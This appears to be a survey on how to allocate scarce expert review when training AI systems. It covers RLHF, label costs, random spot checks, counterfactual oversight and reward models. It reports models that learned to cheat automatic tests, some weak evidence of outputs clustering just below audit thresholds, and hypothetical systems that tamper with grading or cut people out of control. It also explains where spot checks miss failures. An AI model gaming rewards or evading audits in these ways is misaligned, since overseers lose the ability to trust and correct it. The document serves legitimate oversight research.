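# Allocating scarce expert oversight across AI training data

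## Why expert judgment is scarce and what it is spent on

Developers improve AI systems largely by judging the systems' outputs. A person or a program rates an answer, a piece of code or a legal memo, and training then makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Almost anyone can judge simple outputs, but a diagnosis or a structural calculation needs a qualified person, who may take minutes or days to assess it while the system produces thousands more. Allocating expert oversight means deciding which outputs that person should review and what to do with the rest.

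An expert label is a qualified person's judgment of one output, and it counts as the best available measure of whether the output is good. A cheap label is a less reliable judgment that costs far less. It can come from a rule, a non-expert, or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs. The labelling budget is the total money or expert time available for judgments.

### How a language model learns from judgments

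A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict how probable each next word or word fragment is. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable but not especially helpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard steps that developers take next.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write ideal answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. This gives it a basic ability to follow instructions. But writing every answer takes a lot of people's time, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer.

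Comparing is easier than composing, so developers next collect comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In one example that Liu and colleagues use, the question is who the South African president is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a suggestion to check for recent changes; the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Many such choices train a reward model, a model that predicts the score a person would give and whose score then serves as the reward in training. Typically it is itself a language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number r. The usual assumption connecting scores with choices is

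P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities.

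The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model can learn to write answers that score highly without being any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty limits this problem but can't correct the reward model's errors.

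No person needs to read anything in that last step. The reward model applies what it learned from a limited set of human judgments to every output the training run produces, so a mistake it picked up from those judgments can recur across all the outputs.

### What an expert label costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, provides some of the better measurements of reviewing time. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by people, and each comparison took them over an hour. For the main results, they graded every model nine times on each of 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is roughly a working year of expert time.

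For those 220 tasks, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, uses figures of 404 minutes for an expert to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 drafts the same work in about four and a half minutes, so checking a draft takes about 24 times as long as producing it. If an expert reviews every draft, the process can be at most about 3.7 times as fast as an unaided expert, however fast the model becomes. The 109 minutes is the time graders spent on at least two pieces of work, so checking a single output might be faster.

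*Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of remote-work projects, asked its evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes comparing a model's work with a person's, and at most 30 when they had two models' work to inspect.

Expert time is also expensive. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report, experts who work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI laboratories, earn $111 an hour on average, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. Both figures come from Mercor. Some advertised rates are much higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Mercor's chief executive also claims that the laboratories want three to four times as many experts as his company can supply. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the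 rates do suggest a tight market.

At $111 an hour, a 109-minute review costs about $200. Researchers often assume much lower prices. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) assumes $5 for a human judgment and a cent or less for a model's. Five dollars buys less than three minutes of work from Mercor's average expert, yet even at that price, judging 10,000 outputs once costs $50,000. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) measured the time clinicians spent writing rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an output). Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes, or $29.50 at an assumed $100 an hour, while a language model wrote rubrics for two cents each.

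Expert labels are expensive, and they are not certain either. On GDPval, two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Some of that disagreement is taste, since graders also weighed style and format. Still, one expert label on this kind of work is a noisy measurement, and a cheap label can match experts almost as often as another expert does. The five-point gap is an average, so it doesn't show where the automated grader goes wrong, and the grader could be wrong in the same way every time.

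Given such costs, people review very little of what models do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff review less than 0.01% of internal AI agent activity.

### A limited budget and an imperfect proxy

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the classic statement of the problem, which it calls scalable oversight. The designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it costs too much to do often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. The paper treats this as one way a machine learning system can cause accidents, separate from cases where the designer writes down the wrong objective.

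Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. But a robot rewarded for the absence of visible dirt can hide the mess under the rug. To address this, they suggest combining "limited calls to the true objective function with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy", where a call is one evaluation and the proxy is either already available to the designer or learned by the system. They frame this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward only some of the time.

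The definition applies almost unchanged to language models. An expert label is an evaluation of the true objective, and a reward model or model judge is the proxy.

Later papers often use "scalable oversight" to mean something else. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from Anthropic, defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses it to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Both definitions reflect the worry that the supervisor may be unable to tell good work from bad, however much is paid for supervision.

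Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, accepts that this can happen but thinks it is the less central case. More often, he argues, a person could work out whether a given action was good by spending a great deal of time on it, but the system takes too many actions to review each one this way. The developer therefore has to set a per-action oversight budget of human labour, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewer can catch. Better oversight techniques reduce the human time needed for a given quality of review. The distinction between the two cases breaks down for a sufficiently subtle action, since reviewing it might take the whole AI project's budget. Shlegeris replies that much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it very plausible that a dangerous action by such a model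 would escape reviewers working within their actual budget, but implausible that it would escape them if they could spend the entire project budget on it.

A reader commenting on the essay asked what it could mean to understand a single action, given that one left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. The example given in reply was a change to a code base. The reviewer has to understand the task, the relevant code and the tests well enough to judge how good the fix is and whether it opens a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix.

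Shlegeris bases the argument on intuition and has no measurements. GDPval fits it reasonably well, since experts could rank seven hours of work in under two. But human professionals supplied those tasks, so they can't show the point at which people can no longer understand the work. If Shlegeris is right about the near term, it may be better to buy fewer, more expensive labels. If larger models learn more from each label, developers could benefit from spending hours on each of a few outputs instead of minutes on each of many, as they do now.

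He also separates two ways in which oversight of adequate quality can still fall short. The budget can yield too few labels, which is a throughput problem, or the labels can arrive too late, which is a latency problem. An agent waiting for approval sits idle, and a model that learns continuously from its own recent outputs learns less well from verdicts on outdated ones. Paying for more reviewer hours helps with throughput but does little for latency if a single careful review takes two days.

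### Teaching, estimating and stopping

A developer can use an expert label to teach a model, to estimate how often the model errs, or to stop a particular bad output. The best way to choose which outputs to label depends on the use, and a budget that suits one use can be close to useless for another.

The value of a training label depends on how much it improves the model, not on whether the labelled output is typical. Labelling a hundred easy answers that the model already gets right teaches it very little, so it makes sense to look for outputs that are confusing or new.

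Estimating an error rate is different because the sample has to represent everything the expert did not see. As *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains, labels on randomly chosen items give an estimate that is right on average but can be far off when there are few labels. Choosing the items the model is least certain about, as is common in training, will probably overstate the error, since those items tend to be harder than average. The paper's solution is to select items at random but give likely errors a higher chance of selection, then weight each label to correct for the uneven selection.

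When an expert reviews outputs to stop bad ones, what a label reveals about other outputs doesn't matter. The expert should review the outputs where a defect is most likely and would do the most harm, and has to do so before they take effect. Delay is a nuisance when labels are used to teach a model, but here a late review can't stop the output.

The running example is a developer with 100,000 outputs, 2% of which are defective. The developer doesn't know this rate. The labelling budget covers 1,000 expert labels. At 109 minutes each, they would take one person most of a working year, and labelling every output would take about 90 years. The developer also has a model judge that flags 80% of the defective outputs and 5% of the sound ones.

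Suppose all 1,000 labels go to spot checks, in which experts examine randomly chosen outputs after the model has produced them. The experts will find about 20 defects, and the developer will estimate the error rate at about 2%. Another random thousand might contain 16 defects, or 25. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to random sampling alone. For a share p estimated from n random labels, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. When p is 0.02 and n is 1,000, that is 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, here between roughly 1.1% and 2.9%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

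The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs, and it holds as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. A thousand spot checks would therefore measure a 2% error rate about as well among ten million outputs as among the 100,000 in the example. But they would stop only a small share of the defects in either case. In the example, the audit rate (the fraction of outputs that an expert examines) is 1%, so the checks catch about 1% of the 2,000 defects and leave about 1,980 in place.

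If the experts instead label only outputs that the model judge flags, they find many more defects. The judge flags 1,600 defective outputs and 4,900 sound ones, so 1,000 labels spread randomly over those 6,500 would find about 246 defects, twelve times as many as before. But treating these labels as a sample of all outputs would suggest that a quarter of all outputs are bad. As training examples, 246 defects are much better than 20, and the 754 false alarms could help correct the judge's tendency to flag sound outputs. However, the labels include none of the 400 defects that the judge passes, which are the errors it most needs to be trained on. A random sample of 1,000 from all outputs would have included about four of them.

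How much the undiscovered defects matter depends on the stakes. Failures are low-stakes if developers can correct them after several have occurred. In that case, Christiano writes in *low stakes alignment*, only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Failures are high-stakes if even one is unacceptable, and a good estimate of how often they happen does not prevent the next one.

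## Random spot checks as a training signal

Developers can also train a system on the random spot checks that measure its error rate. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a version of this idea counterfactual oversight. His motive is cost. In his project summary, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute grant announcement *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), he argues that human control over every decision becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves.

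### A person in the counterfactual loop

Christiano's Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop* starts from three familiar arrangements, in which a system runs without supervision, does what a person tells it to do, or acts while a person watches and steps in if necessary. The essay then adds a fourth, in which the system flips a biased coin each time it needs human feedback. The coin comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and only then does a person get the relevant context and give a judgment. Whether or not the person is asked, the system predicts what they would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction.

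Because the judgment can arrive long after the decision, a person can spend hours evaluating a choice the system made in seconds, and can oversee many machines at once. At Christiano's example rate, a person would judge about one in 100,000 decisions.

Predicting a judgment that nobody will give is an ordinary conditional prediction. The system can't predict how the coin will land, so it only has to predict what the person will say if it lands heads.

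The system does have to consult people sometimes, because people who step in very rarely will forget what they are supposed to do, and because the predictor needs examples to learn from. A more capable predictor needs fewer examples. Christiano describes a system that hears someone ask for care with some boxes and infers that the person would object to dropping them, without ever having seen a box dropped. A weaker system may need to consult people regularly, though many similar systems can share the resulting labels.

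### Why checked and unchecked cases look the same

A second essay, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, presents the procedure as a way to collect training data. Developers normally label some examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The system can fail if the examples become outdated or contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

Under counterfactual oversight, the system first acts on a real case. A random draw then determines whether a person will evaluate the action. If so, the evaluation becomes a training example, the developer updates the system, and the process continues with the updated version.

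Christiano claims that if an unpredictable draw selects the training cases, there can be no noticeable difference between them and deployment cases. Any feature that separated the two when the system acted would also predict the draw. The system therefore can't behave well only on the cases that someone will check. If it does well on those, it must also do well on the rest, apart from sampling error.

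This argument holds only if the cases to be checked are chosen unpredictably and training continues during deployment, since a sample of last month's cases represents only last month. The evaluator must also be sound, because random selection makes the checked cases representative but performance is still judged by the evaluator's opinion. Finally, the developer must be able to tolerate the delay between a bad action and the update that discourages it.

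### Multiplying audited rewards by 1/p

The simplest way to use spot checks in reinforcement learning is to divide each audited reward by the audit rate and count every unaudited reward as zero.

Let r be the reward that an expert would give an output. Let s be the gradient of the output's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that output more likely. Training follows the policy gradient, the average of r × s over the model's outputs. With spot checks, the developer replaces r with r/p if an expert audits the output and with 0 otherwise. For any one output, the average over the random draw is

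p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r.

The draw doesn't affect s, so the expected policy gradient is the same as if experts had audited everything. The average of the squared reward, called the second moment, is different:

p × (r/p)² + (1 − p) × 0² = r²/p.

At an audit rate of 1%, the second moment is a hundred times as large. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a closely related estimator is right on average even if the audit rate varies between outputs, as long as the developer knows each rate and none is zero. They also warn that low rates produce large weights and more noise.

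Suppose a model with one parameter gives answers A and B equally often. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and s is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If experts audit everything, half the outputs contribute 0.5 and the other half contribute nothing, so the gradient is 0.25. At a 1% audit rate, only one output in 200 is an audited A. It contributes 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the average is still 0.25, but the second moment rises from 0.125 to 12.5.

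Suppose the developer wants a standard error of 0.025, a tenth of the gradient. Full auditing takes 100 outputs. A 1% audit rate takes 19,900 outputs, about 199 of them audited, so the developer pays for about twice as many labels, and the model learns nothing from the other 19,700 or so outputs. Random auditing therefore doesn't help the model learn more from each expert label. Its advantage is that the system is producing those outputs anyway, and the labelled ones are a fair sample of them.

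Developers can remove some of the noise without extra audits by subtracting a constant from every reward, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the running example, with 100,000 outputs and a 1% audit rate, suppose a sound output earns 1 and a defective one earns 0. The estimate of the average reward then has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, because each of the many sound outputs counts as 100 if audited. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that a sound output earns 0 and a defective one earns −1, cuts the standard error to 0.45 points, about the same as for the simple random sample of 1,000. A model that predicts each output's reward can reduce the noise further, because only its errors then need multiplying by 1/p.

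### Experiments with partly audited rewards

Three papers from September and October 2026 use random audits to train small language models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters). The audits use a more reliable program or a larger reward model rather than human experts. Unaudited outputs keep the reward from a weaker grader instead of getting zero.

Moya and colleagues had a model replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, while an automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. The prompt included a hint with an incorrect beginning and a correct ending, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary training, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction based on audits of accepted answers. Auditing all of them raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%, a small loss for far fewer audits.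 The task may be unusually favourable, though, because the model keeps making the same easily recognised mistake.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested audits in a harder setting, using programming and arithmetic tasks in which models had already learned to cheat the automatic tests. On the programming task, a cheat received a reward of 3.5 if no audit caught it and −2.5 if one did. With random audits of 33% of passing answers, the average reward for cheating was about 1.5, still higher than the 0.5 for an honest failure. By the end of training, 46% to 56% of answers were cheats, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

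On the arithmetic task, they divided the correction by the audit rate. A passing answer earned 1.2, and the intended reward for a cheat was −0.8. At an audit rate of 28%, a caught cheat therefore received 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28, or about −5.9, which makes the average reward over audited and unaudited cheats exactly −0.8. Cheating fell below 1% in all three runs.

However, these models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with a selective method. That method used the same budget rule but first audited groups of answers in which few had passed. A different 1/p correction, applied to whole groups of answers, did 8.0 to 11.5 points worse than the selective method. Auditing every answer gives the same expected update as that group correction, yet it stayed within about two points of the selective method. Li and colleagues conclude that the loss came from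 the randomness of the estimate and the way the audits were allocated, not from the average update.

They also found a problem with GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A very large penalty inflates that standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty's effect. In a group of four cheats and four honest failures with one cheat caught, the caught cheat scores −2.42, while the other three cheats score +0.59 each, so the model learns to produce more answers like those three. With this normalisation, the 1/p correction is no longer right on average. In a single run that used it, cheating levelled off at 19%.

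Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested lower audit rates. They trained a model against a reward model and used two larger reward models for the audits. An audited output received the larger models' average score, minus a fine if the smaller model had overrated it by too much. They raised the fine as audits became rarer, keeping the audit rate times the fine constant. Judge models preferred the trained model's answers to those of its starting version 71.4% of the time at an audit rate of 20%, compared with 67.2% at 2% and 66.6% without audits. At 2%, a few fined outputs dominated each update, with training signals as extreme as −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%. This noise may not explain the whole gap between the two rates, since more frequent audits also mean that the larger models score more of the outputs.

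That 2% audit rate is the lowest in the three papers, and it barely improved the judged quality of the answers. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that staff at AI companies review a far smaller share of internal agent activity, so the experiments provide little evidence about training with audits at current review rates.

### Where spot checks fail

If a system can predict which outputs will escape auditing, it can learn to behave differently on them. Wang and colleagues tested for this by auditing outputs whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. They found 3.7% more outputs just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion. The formula also fails for outputs that experts never audit, because their audit probability p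 is 0 and no weighting can recover their unobserved rewards.

Random spot checks are also likely to miss rare failures. If each item has probability p of being audited and a type of failure occurs k times, the chance of auditing at least one instance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is just under 10% for a failure that occurs ten times, and a failure must occur 69 times for the chance to reach about 50%. The thousand spot checks in the running example would probably miss a type of defect that occurs only ten times, so finding such defects takes a targeted search.

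By the time an expert audits a type of failure, it has usually happened many times. At a 1% audit rate, the first instance an expert sees is on average the hundredth to occur, and more will follow while the expert reviews it and the developer retrains the model. This is acceptable if the failures are minor. But in *low stakes alignment* Christiano also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize control from people, because otherwise the developer may never get to retrain them. Arbital's essay on the counterfactual loop concedes that a flexible system that wanted to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so, with or without random checks.

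Wei Dai (2019) warns in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a system still adjusting to new conditions may behave very badly in the meantime. In the comments, he describes a related problem in which two models behave identically throughout training, but one aims for accurate answers and the other aims for a good recorded score. Only the second would tamper with the grading if it got the chance, and random checks can't distinguish the two until that chance arises, when it may be too late.

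Random audits also reproduce the evaluator's mistakes, because on average the model gets the same update it would have got if that evaluator had checked everything. Li and colleagues warn that a checker with blind spots would push the model towards them. Wei Dai's version offers some protection, because the person writes the correct answer without seeing the system's output and so can't be swayed by it. That works if the task is to predict what someone would say, but not if an expert is judging a legal memo, because the expert has to read the memo.

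### Is it practical?

Christiano admits the scheme looks odd and unlike anything developers would build, but he argues in the Arbital essay on training data that it is close to what they already do. They keep collecting data after deployment and try to make their training examples resemble real cases. Ideally, they would train continuously on a random subset of those cases, which is counterfactual oversight. He expects the strict version to be overkill in most situations, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose their training examples. He wants to know whether an almost perfectly robust method exists that requires only reasonable resources. If it does, people will probably find a less demanding method that works well enough.

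This is a good defence of the random draw, which takes almost no effort, but learning from so few labels is hard. With the 1/p method alone, a 0.001% audit rate would mean multiplying each observed reward by 100,000, and the experiments already show problems at a 2% audit rate. Christiano's scheme relies instead on a predictor that can infer the missing judgments from a handful of real ones, but his essays contain no measurements of how many it would need.

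## Reinforcement learning when rewards are rarely observed

Christiano's plan to predict missing judgments is one approach to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the broader problem of learning from rewards that the agent sees only occasionally. Drawing on a 2016 essay by Christiano, Amodei and colleagues define the problem so that the agent's performance still counts on every episode, or complete attempt at a task. The rewards it sees may be chosen at random, as with spot checks, or the agent may request those it would learn most from.

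Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output, so an expensive overseer can easily cost more than everything else in training. Christiano's rule of thumb is that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy (the model in training), developers must run it less than a tenth as often as the policy. At exactly a tenth, oversight costs as much as generating the outputs. The cost ratio is far higher for human experts. If an output costs 20 cents to generate and an expert review costs $200, the rule allows fewer than one review per thousand outputs.

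### What unlabelled episodes can teach

The simplest approach is to discard the unlabelled episodes and train on the rest, but the agent then learns very slowly. Amodei and colleagues want it to learn almost as quickly as if it had seen every reward.

An unlabelled episode still shows what happens after each action. Once a cleaning robot has learned from a few labels that a clean floor earns a high reward, it can use unlabelled episodes to learn which movements make the floor clean. This information is less useful for a language model that writes a single answer and stops, because there is little environment to learn about. For such a model, unlabelled outputs are mainly useful as extra training data, with a predicted reward in place of each missing one.

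The robot can also learn which easily obtained signals to trust. A few detailed evaluations might show that asking the user whether the room is clean predicts the true reward well, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier and nearly as accurate. The robot also has to learn when these signals fail. For example, checking for visible dirt fails when the mess is hidden under a rug. Amodei and colleagues suggest that occasional reliable evaluations could favour agents that keep their easily obtained signals informative. As a first experiment, they propose revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees the reward on every episode.

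### A reward model that keeps up with the policy

The usual solution is to train a reward model on the few labels available, use it to score everything else, and keep adding labels as the policy changes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true reward.

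Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted, and a standard algorithm trained it to earn more predicted reward. People compared pairs of one-to-two-second clips of its recent behaviour and picked the better one. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the choices collected so far, assuming the same relationship between scores and choices that language model developers assume. The researchers trained several reward models and mostly requested comparisons on which the models disagreed.

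With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. On Atari, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game, the results varied. Agents did well at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

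In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, or about 0.1% according to the abstract in the conference proceedings. But the labels were easy, and contractors with no special expertise gave each one in three to five seconds. If each label took 109 minutes, as a GDPval review does, 5,500 labels would take about 10,000 hours, or five working years.

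People also have to keep providing labels throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies.

In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied the case where rewards are available in some settings, such as a laboratory, but not in others where the robot has to work. Their method first trains a policy where rewards are available and treats its behaviour there as a demonstration of how to do the task well. Where rewards are unavailable, the method alternates between inferring a reward function that would explain that behaviour and training a new policy on that function.

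In one test of this approach, a simulated robot shaped like a cheetah learned to jump a low wall with rewards and then practised on a higher one without them. Across a range of heights, it cleared the wall 79% of the time, compared with 56% without the unrewarded practice and 86% when it received the true reward throughout.

A reward model that learned only from the labelled settings was less reliable. Practising with it raised the cheetah's success rate to 73%, but cut success from 65% to 29% on a task that involved steering around an obstacle. Finn and colleagues' method reached 79% on the same task. Practising with the true reward gave only 36%, so the reward model's errors may not explain the whole drop. Still, practising against a fixed reward model can leave a policy worse than no practice at all.

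### Correcting predictions with audits

Audits can remove the reward model's bias from training. Let r be the expert's reward for an output, r̂ the reward model's prediction, and p the probability of an audit. The developer trains on

r̂ + (a/p) × (r − r̂),

where a is 1 if an expert audits the output and 0 otherwise. Since a equals 1 with probability p, the average of a/p is 1, and the average of the whole expression is r̂ + (r − r̂) = r. However bad the predictions are, the training reward is right on average. The variance due to the random draw is

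(r − r̂)² × (1 − p)/p.

If the prediction is always zero, this correction is the plain 1/p method. At an audit rate of 1%, (1 − p)/p is 99. For an output with a true reward of 1, the estimated reward has a variance of 99 if the prediction is 0, but 0.99 if the prediction is 0.9. The arithmetic experiment by Li and colleagues used this kind of correction, with the automatic test's reward as the prediction.

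The developer has to finalize the reward model's predictions before drawing outputs to audit. If the reward model has already learned from an audited label, its error on that output will look too small, and the correction will no longer be right on average. One remedy is to use each new label for a correction before training the reward model on it.

A prediction also has to be better than an obvious guess. In the running example, with rewards of 0 for sound outputs and −1 for defective ones, predicting 0 for everything is wrong on 2,000 outputs and again gives a standard error of 0.45 percentage points at a 1% audit rate. Using the model judge's flags as predictions is wrong on 5,300 outputs (400 missed defects and 4,900 false alarms) and raises the standard error to 0.72 points. The flags become useful if the developer predicts the average reward in each group, which is −0.246 for flagged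 outputs and −0.004 for the rest. The standard error is then 0.40 points, only slightly better than without the judge.

Amodei and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning algorithms already fit something like a reward predictor, because they subtract an estimate of the expected reward to reduce noise. But Christiano and colleagues trained the policy on the reward model's predictions alone, without a 1/p correction. This avoids the noise from large weights but leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected. A consistent error pushes the policy the same way on every update, so it doesn't average out as noise tends to.

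### Over-optimisation and fresh labels

Training against an uncorrected reward model usually helps at first. If it continues too long, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality an expert would see starts to fall. This is called over-optimisation. Training makes overrated outputs more common, so a mistake that affected one output in a thousand at the start could affect most of them by the end. The original labels may include no examples of this mistake.

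In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured this effect in two language models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Each learned from the scores of a grader built from the same model. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, so the researchers could track the expert's score throughout training. With a basic grading prompt, that score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. The decline was hard to reverse, so the researchers tried to stop training before it began.

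They then tested whether fresh labels help. In the Qwen3-8B experiments, they updated the grader several times with labels on the policy's latest stories, kept each version, and used each one to train a new policy from scratch. All the versions agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the untrained policy, but after several hundred training steps, the later versions agreed with the expert better. Training with the second or third version matched the results of training on the expert's own scores. Training with the first version, which had been updated only with labels on the untrained policy's stories, did not.

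Ye and Benton also tried to predict when training will go wrong. For a given prompt, an output's advantage is how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. A small training step should improve the expert's score if the grader's advantages correlate positively with the expert's. This correlation helped in choosing between similar graders, but the expert's score sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. Measuring it cleanly took around a thousand expert labels.

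### Learning from written feedback

An expert who has spent an hour on an output knows much more about it than a single score conveys. Ye and Benton therefore had their expert model write a critique as well as a score, and used both to update the grader during training.

In one design, a language model turned ten graded examples into a rubric for the grader's prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers generated 20 candidate prompts at a time and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. They trained for 50 steps, had the expert check about 100 outputs, and wrote new prompts if quality had fallen. They used most of the expert labels for these checks and for choosing between prompts.

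The other design was to fine-tune the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and to repeat this every few hundred steps with labels on the policy's latest outputs. The smallest version for Qwen3-8B used 3,000 labels at the start and 1,500 more at each update. The first batch had to be large because training on only a few examples made the grader agree less with the expert.

The baseline for each method is training on the expert's scores alone, which took on the order of 100,000 labels and raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that improvement each method achieved and how many times fewer expert labels it needed.

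| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, updated during training | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, fewer labels | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, more labels | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics gave Haiku 4.5 no advantage over the basic prompt, possibly because it was already a better grader. Fine-tuning worked well for both models, and the written critiques seem to have been important. When Qwen3-8B's grader learned only from scores, with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update. The grader did as well learning from critiques alone as it did from critiques and scores together.

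These savings are large, but the study provides less evidence about human experts. The expert model's scores varied by four or five points when it graded the same story again, but it easily produced thousands of detailed critiques. If a person took half an hour to write one, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours. A person might also disagree with the grader in ways that another language model would not. The researchers tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

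### When seeing a reward has a price

In active reinforcement learning, each look at a reward lowers the agent's score by a fixed amount, the query cost. The agent still earns the rewards it doesn't see, and its goal is to maximise total reward minus total query costs. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) analysed the simplest case, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options whose average rewards it doesn't know.

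Regret here is the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, plus the query costs. Worst-case regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(1/2) when observation is free and n^(2/3) when each query has a cost. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million rounds. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. Trying the slightly worse one normally loses only the small gap in reward between them, but observing the result adds the full query cost however small the gap is.

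The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query faces the same choice in the next round, with the same information and less time to benefit from an answer. Deciding when to stop is harder, because one more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values queries one at a time will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries it would take to change which option the agent prefers, and compare their total cost with the expected loss from stopping now.

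A reward is worth requesting only if seeing it could change what the agent does. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so requesting that position's value is pointless. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives the example of a path with a fork near the end, where the agent should request rewards only at the fork because it can't avoid the earlier steps.

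An agent can reasonably stop requesting feedback for good if its options are fixed and what it has learned about them stays true. Neither condition holds for a reward model when the policy trained with it keeps producing new kinds of output, so Ye and Benton had to keep collecting labels.

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts, moves between states and earns rewards. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor, which has its own state and either shows the agent its reward or shows nothing. It covers cases in which the agent's situation also affects whether it can see a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present.

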